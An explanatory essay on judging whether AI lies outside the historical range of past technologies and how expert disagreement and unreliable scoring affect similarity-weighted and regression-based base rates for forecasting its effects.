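AI may score higher or lower than every past technology on a single attribute. On Silver's Technological Richter Scale, for example, no past invention scores above 9, so an AI that reached 10 would be outside the range. On a scale from 1 to 7, AI can't score above a past technology that already has a 7, as electricity does from three of the four coders in the six-technology example. A forecaster who wants to know whether AI exceeds past technologies should therefore keep raw quantities, such as the number of new users per year.

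AI may also combine ordinary scores in a new way. Suppose four past technologies score (7, 1), (4, 3), (5, 4) and (1, 7) for breadth of use and speed of adoption, and AI scores (6, 6). Both of AI's scores are within the past range of 1 to 7, but no past technology scored as high as 6 on both attributes.

A technology is new in this sense if it lies outside the convex hull of the past technologies' scores. On a two-dimensional chart, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points, and every position in it is a weighted average of those points. The four past technologies' pairs of scores add up to 8, 7, 9 and 8, so no weighted average of them can add up to more than 9. AI's scores add up to 12, so AI lies outside the hull.

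New combinations can be common even where no single value is new. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) distinguished these two kinds of novelty for models that predict where a species could live. They compared climates around the world with the reference data for an Australian shrub. At 10,785 locations, every climate variable was within its reference range, but 6,617 of them (61 percent) combined the variables in unfamiliar ways.

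AI may differ on an attribute that the coding scheme lacks. A scheme that covers only breadth and speed would miss the fact that AI systems can carry out tasks without a person directing each step. An image-recognition experiment shows how this can happen. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by their distance from the training pictures. A randomly chosen dog picture had a 54 percent chance of looking more novel than a picture of an aeroplane, cat or truck, barely better than guessing. The model had never needed to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

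Coders can't disagree about an attribute they weren't asked to score, so reliability can't show whether AI is novel on that attribute. For any new technology, it is easy to find some attribute that makes it unique. Such a difference is a reason to doubt a base rate only if the attribute affects the outcome being forecast.

### Why distance from past cases matters

Political scientists face the same problem when they ask what would have happened if a country had been governed differently. King and Zeng's *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* uses the convex hull to separate interpolation (prediction among known cases) from extrapolation beyond them. A model's formula gives an answer for any input, however absurd. If a model estimates that one more year of education adds $1,000 to annual income, it also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000.

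They prove that the potential for error grows with distance. Take two models that fit the past about equally well and give nearly the same prediction at the centre of the data. If the first model's prediction can change by at most L₁ for each unit of distance, and the second's by at most L₂, then:

largest difference between the models ≈ (L₁ + L₂) × distance from the centre

With limits of 2 and 1 percentage points per unit, the two models can differ by up to 6 points at a distance of 2 and 18 points at a distance of 6. The actual difference may be much smaller, but if it isn't, no past cases are close enough to show which model is right. In *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007), King and Zeng say such conclusions rest on speculation and "convenient but indefensible model assumptions".

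King and Zeng tried the test on a data set that political scientists use to study state failure. A hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 fell outside the hull because the data contained no autocracy that was otherwise similar enough to Canada, while an autocratic Poland in 1990 fell inside. They then switched every autocracy in the data to a full democracy and every full democracy to an autocracy. Only 28.4 percent of the resulting 5,814 cases, each a country in a particular year, were inside the hull.

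The hull test shows only whether a case is inside or outside, so King and Zeng also measure distance. They divide the gap between two cases on each attribute by that attribute's range, then average the results. AI at (6, 6) differs from the past technology at (5, 4) by one point and two points, and both attributes have a range of six, so the distance is 0.25. The other three past technologies are 0.42 to 0.50 away. AI therefore has one fairly close precedent even though it is outside the hull. A technology inside the hull can be further from its nearest precedent than AI is if the past cases all lie near the edge.

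Some critics think the test is too strict. Sambanis and Michaelides proposed alternative measures that rely on assumptions about how the data arose. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, accept that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct, but object that the assumptions can't be tested with observational data. A forecaster with a well-supported theory of how technologies spread could similarly make predictions about AI even if AI lies outside the hull. Those predictions would depend more on the theory than on the base rate.

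### How easily an ordinary technology falls outside

A technology can fall outside the historical range without being unusual. If AI were drawn from the same population as 20 past technologies, it would have a 2/21 chance (about 10 percent) of scoring highest or lowest of the 21 on any one attribute, ignoring ties. With ten independent attributes, it would have a 63 percent chance of falling outside the past range on at least one. The chance of falling outside the hull is higher still, because a new combination of scores can put AI outside it even if no single score is extreme. Correlations between attributes would change these figures.

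In the example with four past technologies, the same arithmetic shows that an ordinary fifth technology would fall outside the range on breadth, speed or both 64 percent of the time if the two were independent. AI's position at (6, 6) is therefore weak evidence that it comes from a different population, but it still means that the past cases give the forecaster little direct guidance.

When there are many attributes, a new case can fall outside the hull of past cases even if there are a huge number of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, checked how often new pictures fell inside the hull of about a million training pictures. When they used 10 of the features computed by a trained image model, 90 percent did, but with 30 features only 1 percent did, although the new pictures came from the same collection. Models can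 perform very well on such pictures, so Balestriero and colleagues reject hull membership as a sign of how well a model will generalise.

Comparisons of technologies have the opposite problem of very few cases. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) warns that once attributes outnumber cases, a new case will almost never be in the hull, which makes the test useless. Two points on a flat chart form only a line segment, and nearly every new point misses it. Similarly, 20 technologies scored on 20 attributes form a shape with no thickness in at least one direction. A forecaster should therefore choose a few attributes that probably affect the outcome, and choose them before seeing where AI falls.

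### The argument from disagreement

The argument that low reliability places AI outside the historical range has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts disagree more about AI than about past technologies.
2. Faults in the coding scheme do not explain the difference.
3. Experts disagree more about cases that are unlike those they know.
4. Therefore, AI is unlike the cases they know.

Existing studies don't establish the first premise, and testing the second would require experts to score AI under a scheme that makes them all rate the same system at the same date and use the scale in the same way. But even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, just as a fever doesn't prove that someone has flu even though flu causes fever. The forecaster would also have to show that experts rarely disagree this much about cases that resemble the ones they know.

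Experts may well disagree more when the evidence is thin. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health disagreed more about less experienced applicants because shorter records left more to the reviewers' judgment, not because the applicants were a new kind of scientist. AI also has a short record, so experts could disagree about it for the same reason even if it turns out to be an ordinary technology.

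### Support from extrapolation

The best support for the third premise comes from the mathematics of prediction. Suppose five past technologies score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on some attribute, and experts want to predict an outcome, such as how many years governments take to regulate a technology. The experts have learned the history from different sources, so their figures for the five outcomes differ slightly. Each expert finds the straight line that best fits their own figures and uses it to predict the outcome for a new technology.

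If the errors in the experts' figures are independent and have the same variance, σ², the variance of their predictions at position x is:

σ² × (1/n + (x − mean)² / S)

Here n is the number of past technologies, and S is the sum of their squared distances from their mean. In this case n is 5, the mean is 3 and S is 10.

| Position of the new technology | Variance of predictions, as a multiple of σ² | Standard deviation compared with position 3 |
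|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

The predictions spread about 4.4 times as widely at 9 as at 3, because small differences between the lines' slopes produce large differences between their predictions far from the data. If experts fit curves with one bend instead of straight lines, the ratio is about 13.

This result requires the experts' errors to be independent. If they had all learned the same figures from the same textbook and used the same kind of line, they would all give the same prediction at 9, which could be wrong. A forecaster also can't infer the distance from the spread without knowing σ, because experts with poor figures for the past cases could disagree as much about a technology at 3 as experts with good figures do about one at 9.

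### Disagreement between machine-learning models

Machine-learning researchers use disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar inputs. To build a deep ensemble, they train several copies of the same model from different random starting points. The copies learn to give similar answers for inputs like their training data, but training does not force them to agree on other inputs. Researchers interpret disagreement between the copies as epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

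The method works to some extent. *probly* (2026) reports that a deep ensemble of image-recognition models clearly outperformed a single model at separating unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. In *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), an ensemble of five models trained on hospital records was used to distinguish newborns, who were unfamiliar, from intensive-care patients like those in the training data. By one measure, the models disagreed 2.7 times as much about newborns on average, but a randomly chosen newborn had only a 75 percent chance of causing more disagreement than a randomly chosen familiar patient.

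A forecaster who scores AI is in a harder position because there is only one new case instead of a whole ward of them, and even a method that detects unfamiliar cases on average can easily be wrong about one. The researchers in the hospital experiment also knew which patients were newborns, so they could count the mistakes. A forecaster can't do this because nobody has an independent list of technologies that lie outside the historical range.

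The models in an ensemble can also agree about inputs that were not in their training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on neural networks that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that an ensemble's disagreement is measured without directly comparing new inputs with the training inputs. If the models have learned very similar solutions, they will differ little even when their shared prediction is wrong. Experts who rely on the same sources may likewise agree on a wrong score.

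Li and colleagues argue that methods that use a model's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar pictures measure the wrong thing. A model trained only on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane a cat, because it has only two labels to choose from and the picture has a feature it associates with cats. When common uncertainty scores were set to accept 95 percent of familiar pictures, they also accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average. The models were also often unsure about familiar pictures that showed several objects.

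Li and colleagues argue that ensembles don't remove this problem. With more training data, uncertainty about the models' parameters falls and the models disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their experiment with another method of estimating epistemic uncertainty, detection got worse as the training set grew. If human experts behave similarly, more study of past technologies could make them agree more about AI without making AI any more like those technologies.

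### Scoring a technology is not predicting its effects

The mathematics of extrapolation and the experiments with ensembles both concern predictions made from known inputs. In the straight-line example, the experts all accept that the new technology is at 9 and disagree only about the outcome. Coders instead decide where on the scale the technology belongs. They can count the industries that use AI this year without extrapolating beyond the past cases.

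The distinction is less clear when coders score the future. An expert who scores AI's breadth in 2040 may well predict it from AI's present breadth and speed, using past technologies as a guide. Experts could then disagree partly because AI's present scores lie far from those of past technologies. But experts' forecasts for an ordinary technology also diverge more the further ahead they look, so low reliability would support the claim that AI lies outside the historical range only if experts disagreed more about AI's future scores than about those of other young technologies.

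### Agreement outside the range and disagreement within it

Suppose all four coders score AI at (6, 6) in the example with breadth and speed. They agree perfectly, and AI is outside the hull of the past technologies. Countable anchors would make this outcome more likely, because coders can agree on an unprecedented number as easily as on a familiar one.

In the six-technology example, the coders disagree widely about AI, but its average score of 5 is well within the range of the past technologies' averages, 2.75 to 6.75. Each coder also placed AI within the range of their own scores for the past technologies.

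Averaging can also hide agreement that AI is outside the historical range. If every past technology scored between 3 and 5, and two coders gave AI a 1 and two gave it a 7, its average of 4 would be inside the range even though all four coders had placed it outside. The forecaster should therefore test each coder's scores separately. In the example with breadth and speed, a coder who scored AI at (4, 4) would place it inside the hull, and one who scored it at (6, 6) would place it outside. If both used the same scores for the past technologies, their disagreement would leave it unclear whether AI is outside the range.

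Researchers could use the past technologies in a crossed design to test whether the third premise is true of human coders. For each past technology, they would calculate its distance from the others and the variance of its scores, then check whether coders disagreed more about the outlying ones. With 40 technologies, a correlation of about 0.31 between distance and variance would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They could try the same test on the lay ratings in the Basel Risk Norms. In both cases, they would have to allow for scores having less room to vary near the ends of the scale, where many outlying technologies are likely to be.

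### Disagreement among economic forecasters

Economists have tested a similar inference for decades. They often lack a direct measure of uncertainty about growth or inflation, so they use disagreement among forecasters as a substitute. They can check this substitute with a few surveys in which each forecaster gives both a best estimate and probabilities for different ranges of outcomes. If disagreement is a good substitute, forecasters' estimates should differ most when individual forecasters are most uncertain.

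*Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) reviews research on whether disagreement among forecasters rises with their uncertainty. Evidence from the US survey, which dates from 1968, is mixed. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a modest positive relationship, and Giordani and Söderlind found a stronger one, though other researchers dispute their method. Rich and Tracy later found a very weak one. Most studies of similar surveys by the Bank of England and the European Central Bank found little support for a relationship. Disagreement and uncertainty rose together in the Bank of England survey once researchers included the global financial crisis, but mainly because of the first part of the crisis.

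The averages could hide a relationship among individuals, so Rich and Tracy (2018), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, followed individual forecasters in the European survey from 1999 to 2017. They found no economically meaningful link between how uncertain forecasters were and how far they were from their colleagues, either before or after the financial crisis. Uncertainty depended largely on the person, with some forecasters consistently more confident than others, while disagreement depended more on the period.

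Disagreement can even rise as uncertainty falls. In *Cyclicality of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Zohar (2021) found that, outside crises, US professional forecasters disagreed more when growth was higher, even though measures of uncertainty were lower at those times. Zohar's explanation is that businesses learn by investing, so when activity is high, more of them gain private information, and their beliefs diverge because each learns something different. Experts who see different AI products in use could similarly disagree because they have gained information about AI.

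The relationship was also negative among US consumers between 1978 and 2019. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.63 between consumers' disagreement about business conditions and a standard measure of macroeconomic uncertainty. Consumers tended to agree more in recessions, possibly because they heard more news about the economy.

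*Uncertainty and macroeconomic forecasts* reports that professional forecasters disagree more when macroeconomic uncertainty is high, but less when financial uncertainty is high. The paper suggests that financial uncertainty encourages them to stay close to the consensus to avoid large errors. Experts who worry about their reputations might likewise converge on a safe score for AI when they feel least able to judge it.

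Lahiri and Sheng, in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, divide total uncertainty into disagreement among forecasters and the expected variability of future shocks that would affect everyone's forecast. Disagreement can differ from total uncertainty because it leaves out these shared shocks. For example, all experts could expect 15 industries to use AI in 2040 while also believing that a war or a new law could cut the number to five.

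Economic forecasters predict familiar quantities many times and soon see the results, so these studies don't test whether experts disagree more about unprecedented cases. The Bank of England's figures from the start of the financial crisis give the argument some support, since that was probably the least familiar period in the survey. But if disagreement doesn't reliably show how uncertain forecasters are about inflation, there is little reason to think it reliably shows how novel AI is.

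### Deep uncertainty

Some definitions of uncertainty include disagreement among experts. Decision analysts commonly use the term "deep uncertainty", in a sense associated with Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. If experts can't agree on how fast firms will adopt AI or on the probability of a catastrophe, AI meets this definition however closely it resembles past technologies.

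This makes it true almost by definition that AI is deeply uncertain if experts disagree about it, but it doesn't make AI historically unique. Experts also disagree about familiar cases, as economists do about when the era of electricity ended. And experts may all agree that nobody knows how an unprecedented technology will develop, which also counts as deep uncertainty.

Economists draw a related distinction between risk, where outcomes are uncertain but their probabilities are known, and Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities themselves are uncertain (Rossi, Sekhposyan and Soupre, *Understanding the Sources of Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, 2017). Someone rolling a fair die faces only risk, but if the die may be loaded, they also face Knightian uncertainty. If AI lies far outside the hull, Knightian uncertainty can arise because models that fit the past equally well may assign very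 different probabilities to AI's outcomes. It can also arise when the set of past cases is small or poor, even if those cases closely resemble AI.

A planner can therefore treat AI as deeply uncertain without deciding whether it lies outside the historical range. Disagreement about which model to use is enough reason to compare results from several. A forecaster who wants to discard the historical cases needs evidence that AI differs from them in ways that affect the outcome.

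### Disagreement as evidence

Disagreement among coders can change the probability that AI lies outside the historical range, even though it doesn't prove that it does. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30 percent probability that AI is outside the range. Low reliability here means unusually high within-technology variance for AI. The forecaster thinks the chance of seeing low reliability is 80 percent if AI is outside the range and still 50 percent if AI is inside, because a vague coding scheme often makes coders disagree anyway.

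If the coders do disagree, Bayes' rule gives:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.24 / 0.59 = 41 percent

Low reliability raises the probability that AI lies outside the historical range only from 30 to 41 percent, because low reliability is common whether AI lies inside or outside it. A tested scheme with clear definitions, a fixed date and countable anchors would make the result more informative. If it reduced the chance of low reliability when AI lies inside the range from 50 to 20 percent, low reliability would raise the probability to 63 percent.

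| Coding scheme | Low reliability if AI is outside | Low reliability if AI is inside | Probability that AI is outside, after low reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 80% | 50% | 41% |
| Tested | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Tested, and helps coders agree on unprecedented cases too | 40% | 20% | 46% |

All of these inputs are illustrative. The last row shows how much the result depends on assuming that a better scheme reduces disagreement only for cases inside the range. A count of industries would probably help coders agree even if AI has no precedent. If so, a tested scheme adds much less than the 63 percent figure suggests. Researchers could estimate these inputs by comparing how often coders disagreed about outlying and typical past technologies, but estimates from 20 or 40 technologies would be rough.

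The starting probability also depends on what "outside" means. If it means outside the hull, 30 percent is far too low, because with 20 past technologies and ten independent attributes, even an ordinary technology has at least a 63 percent chance of being outside. If it means that AI differs on an attribute missing from the scheme, low reliability on the other attributes may be equally likely whether or not AI is outside. The probability would then stay at 30 percent however much the coders disagreed.

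The scores themselves can matter more than how much the coders disagree. Under the tested scheme, a forecaster who looked only at the variance would respond to high reliability by lowering the probability that AI is outside the hull from 30 to about 10 percent. That would be a mistake if the coders had all scored AI at (6, 6), which is outside the hull.

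## What unreliable scores do to a base rate

Disagreement about AI's scores can move a forecast from very unlikely to very likely, even if AI lies well within the range of past technologies. In the six-technology example, suppose an outcome followed electricity and the printing press but not nuclear fission, recombinant DNA or cryptography. The unweighted base rate is 40 percent. If the forecaster gives more weight to the technologies most like AI, the base rate depends on which coder's score for AI they use.

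### From scores to similarity weights

One common rule gives each past technology a weight of exp(−distance), where distance is the gap between AI's score and the technology's average score. The weight is 1 if the two scores match, 0.37 if they are one point apart, and 0.14 if they are two points apart. The similarity-weighted base rate is the total weight of the technologies that had the outcome, divided by the total weight of all five.

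| AI's score | Electricity | Printing press | Cryptography | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear fission | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (Coder 1) | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 4 (Coder 2) | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 6 (Coder 3) | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 77% |
| 3 (Coder 4) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 5 (average) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 63% |

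An error in AI's score changes the weights of all five past technologies, while an error in one past technology's score changes only that technology's weight. The coders disagree less about the past technologies, but those disagreements still affect the base rates. If each coder's own scores replace the averages for the past technologies, the base rates become 93, 41, 85 and 3 percent. Coder 2's figure more than doubles because that coder gave AI and the printing press the same score.

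The rule has some theoretical support. *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) sets out conditions under which a person's predictions amount to a similarity-weighted average of past outcomes, as when a doctor judges an operation's chance of success from earlier patients. *Axiomatization of an Exponential Similarity Function* (Billot, Gilboa and Schmeidler, 2004) adds conditions that lead to the exponential form. But these conditions don't determine how quickly the weights should fall as distance grows. If the forecaster doubles every distance, the coders' base rates range from 2 to 99 percent. With weights of 1/(1 + distance), they range from 22 to 63 percent. Gilboa and colleagues recommend estimating the similarity function from past cases, but five technologies are far too few for that.

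### Averaging scores and averaging base rates

The four coders' base rates average 49 percent, but using their average score for AI, which is 5, gives a base rate of 63 percent. A planner who acts on any probability above 50 percent would act on the second figure but not the first.

The two differ because the base rate doesn't rise in a straight line with AI's score. AI's average score of exactly 5 matches the printing press's score, so the printing press supplies more than half of the total weight, although no coder gave AI a 5. If Coder 1 had given AI a 6 instead of a 7, the average would be 4.75 and the base rate would fall from 63 to 51 percent.

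Averaging the scores makes sense if AI has one true position and the coders make independent errors around it. But the average of four scores this scattered has a standard error of 0.91. If the forecaster allows for that uncertainty by modelling AI's true score as a bell curve centred on 5, the base rate is about 53 percent, so the 63 percent figure is too high even when averaging makes sense.

Averaging the base rates treats the coders' scores as equally likely to be right. This is appropriate when coders have rival theories about how far AI will spread. But if Coder 1 scored AI in 2040 and Coder 4 scored today's products, the forecaster should report a separate base rate for each instead of averaging.

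### Regression on attributes

Similarity weighting can't extend a trend. As Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge, if past outcomes rise steadily over time, the method still predicts an average of past values. Regression instead estimates a slope, the change in the outcome for each extra point on an attribute.

A straight line fitted to the five past technologies rises by 31 percentage points per level. It gives 58 percent whether the forecaster averages the coders' scores or their predictions, because both methods always give the same result with a straight line. But it gives 120 percent for Coder 1's score and −3 percent for Coder 4's. Logistic regression keeps predictions between 0 and 100 percent, but it has no finite best-fitting slope here, because both technologies with the outcome score higher than all three without it.

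Random error in the scores also flattens the slope. Some technologies score too high and others too low, which spreads the scores out without changing the outcomes. For a single attribute, *Reflection on modern methods* gives the rule:

expected slope = true slope × reliability

The reliability here is the intraclass correlation. At 0.62, a true rise of 10 percentage points per level would appear as 6.2 points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives a worked example in which random error in scores for the specificity of students' goals reduced the slope between specificity and performance from 0.49 to 0.29.

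AI has no outcome yet, so the regression uses only past technologies. Reliability for those is 0.84 for one coder and 0.95 for the average of four, so a slope based on the average scores would shrink by only about 5 percent. The alpha of 0.62 for all six technologies exaggerates this loss. For logistic regression, the rule is only approximate. According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, the approximation requires a small to moderate effect, a small measurement error, or both.

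The loss also depends on the units. A vague scale for breadth has no natural unit, so an analyst may rescale the scores to have a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee (2025), in *Attenuation Bias with Latent Predictors*, show that the slope then shrinks only by the square root of the reliability, because rescaling reverses some of the extra spread that error creates. At a reliability of 0.62, the loss is 21 percent, and an analyst who corrected for a 38 percent loss would get a slope 27 percent too large. Jerzak and Jessee estimate the reliability by splitting the evidence in half and correlating the scores from the two halves. A forecaster could do this with two pairs of coders.

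Jerzak and Jessee also warn against a popular way of allowing for uncertainty, which is to run the regression on many random draws of the scores and average the slopes. Each draw adds new error to scores that already contain some. If the forecaster drew one coder's score at random for each technology, the average slope would be about 84 percent of the true one, compared with 95 percent if they used the average scores.

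### Several correlated attributes

Error in the scores doesn't always shrink a slope when a regression includes more than one attribute. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* (Yu, Zoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that it always does among 12 common mistakes.

Suppose breadth of use raises the chance of an outcome by 10 percentage points per standard deviation and speed of adoption has no effect, but the two correlate at 0.6. Coders score speed perfectly and breadth with a reliability of 0.62. A regression on both, without rescaling the noisy scores, would give breadth a slope of 5.1 instead of 10, and speed a slope of 2.9 instead of 0. Speed's slope includes part of breadth's effect because speed helps predict true breadth, which the noisy scores measure imperfectly. A forecaster using this regression would raise the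 forecast for AI because it spread quickly, even though speed has no effect on the outcome.

The errors may also be correlated, since a coder who is excited about a technology may overrate both its breadth and its speed. *Variance as a predictor of health outcomes* (2022) notes that when errors are correlated, the direction of the bias depends on how they are related. Dividing each slope by that attribute's reliability is therefore not a safe correction.

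### Error in AI's own score

Even a forecaster who knew the true slope would have to decide how much to trust the score given to AI. *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* (Jiang and Ma, 2024) treats this as a separate and harder problem, because it also requires knowing how the true scores vary across cases.

Coder 1's score of 7 for AI probably contains some error, so the best guess for AI's true score lies between 7 and the past technologies' average of 4.4. The true scores of past technologies have an estimated variance of 2.27, and coders' scores for AI have a variance of 3.33. The reliability of one coder's score for AI is therefore 2.27/(2.27 + 3.33), or 0.41. This puts the best guess 41% of the way from 4.4 to 7, at about 5.5.

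The uncorrected slope already makes a similar adjustment, because it is flatter than the true slope. If AI's score were as reliable as the past technologies' scores, the uncorrected slope would give the right prediction, and correcting it would make the prediction worse. But AI's score is much less reliable, so this adjustment is too small.

Medical researchers face this problem when a clinic measures patients differently from the study used to build a prediction model, for example by asking their weight instead of weighing them. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues simulated such differences in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019) and found that the differences can make predicted risks too high or too low, sometimes by enough that the model may no longer be clinically useful.

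Moving AI's score towards the past average also assumes that AI comes from the same population as the past technologies. If it doesn't, the adjustment could remove a real difference.

### Ways to report and combine divided scores

The table shows what several options would do to the example, using exp(−distance) throughout.

| Option | Base rate |
|---|---|
| One figure per coder | 91%, 19%, 77%, 8% |
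| Average of the coders' base rates | 49% |
| AI at the coders' average score | 63% |
| The same, allowing for error in the average | 53% |
| Seven levels merged into three | 70%, 40%, 70%, 17% |
| Each coder's figure moved towards a 40% prior | 65%, 25%, 59%, 19% |
| Breadth of use dropped | 40% |

Publishing a separate base rate for each of the four coders keeps their disagreement visible. But each rate includes all of that coder's errors, and a planner who needs one probability may choose the rate from the coder they already agree with.

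Averaging the coders' scores gives the planner one number but hides their disagreement. In *How and How Much Does Expert Error Matter?*, Marquardt (2019) simulated errors in experts' scores for discrimination and used the scores to predict the onset of conflict. Simple averages were about as robust as a model of each expert's thresholds. A structural equation model did best, and medians were among the least robust.

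The type of average matters most for rare outcomes. In the example, the geometric mean of the coders' odds gives 47 percent, close to the ordinary average of 49. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, combined several reference classes, such as extinctions caused by newly intelligent species and defects in consumer products, to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. The arithmetic mean was 3.75 percent and the geometric mean 0.03 percent, because the highest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean and very low ones pull a geometric mean down. Those estimates came from different reference classes, which Freitas-Groff weighted partly by intuition, rather than from different coders, but a panel with similarly scattered base rates would face the same choice between averages.

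If the variance of AI's scores stayed at 3.33, expanding the panel from four coders to 20 would cut the standard error of AI's average score from 0.91 to 0.41. Adding coders is the best remedy for independent error, but it wouldn't help with mistakes the coders share or a dispute between two theories.

Language models would cost less than expert coders, but they may be unreliable on the same cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, agreement between subject specialists fell from 93 to 60 percent on texts where the models disagreed. Models may therefore be more useful for finding difficult items before the experts start than for deciding how to score them.

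**Merging scale levels.** A forecaster could merge the seven levels into three (1–3, 4–5 and 6–7), since coders may be able to tell high from low even if they can't tell a 6 from a 7. Exact agreement on the past technologies would rise from 33 to 67 percent, but alpha would fall from 0.82 to 0.73 because merging also discards real differences. Yu and colleagues likewise reject the idea that coarser categories make noisy data more reliable. The coders' base rates look closer together in the table only because distances are shorter on a three-level scale. Multiplying the distances by three restores the original range, and the base rates then run from 2 to 97 percent.

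Leaving out an attribute that coders can't score consistently keeps their errors out of the forecast. If breadth is the only attribute, the forecast returns to the unweighted base rate of 40 percent. If there are several attributes, dropping one that affects the outcome can bias the slopes of the others. Yu and colleagues suggest running an analysis with and without a doubtful variable and reporting both results.

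Dropping disputed attributes can also make AI look more ordinary than it is. Suppose coders also score autonomy, the degree to which a technology carries out tasks without a person directing each step. Each past technology gets two 1s and two 2s, while AI gets 4, 5, 6 and 7. Alpha for the past technologies is −0.27, because they all have the same average score, and AI's variance is five times theirs. A forecaster might drop autonomy for either reason. Yet every coder scored AI at least two points above any score for a past technology. AI's average position is the same as the printing press's when autonomy is left out, but including it puts AI four points from its nearest precedent, if distances on the two attributes are added together.

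The extra four points reduce every past technology's weight by the same proportion, so the base rate is 63 percent with or without autonomy. But the total weight falls from 1.87 to 0.03. A forecaster should publish that total alongside the base rate, since it shows how much similar history the forecast is based on.

**Moving towards a prior.** Gilboa and colleagues note that if every case is equally similar, their formula gives the plain average of past outcomes. A forecaster can move partway towards that average by adding an imaginary technology with a weight of 1 and a 40 percent chance of the outcome. With AI scored at 5, the base rate is then 55 percent if autonomy is left out and 41 percent if it is included, because the prior counts for more when the real precedents are less similar to AI. This limits the effect of a doubtful score without discarding it, but the weight of 1 is arbitrary,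 and the 40 percent comes from the same past technologies, which may be a poor guide if AI is very different from all of them.

The forecast also needs a wider range, because five cases are too few to estimate the underlying frequency precisely. Freitas-Groff used a prior that in effect adds half a case with the outcome and half a case without it. If two of the five cases had the outcome, the estimate is 42 percent with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, before any allowance for disagreement about AI. The choice of prior matters more for outcomes that have never happened. If none of the five technologies had led to the outcome, Freitas-Groff's prior would give 8 percent, while a prior that adds one full case with the outcome and one without it would give 14 percent.
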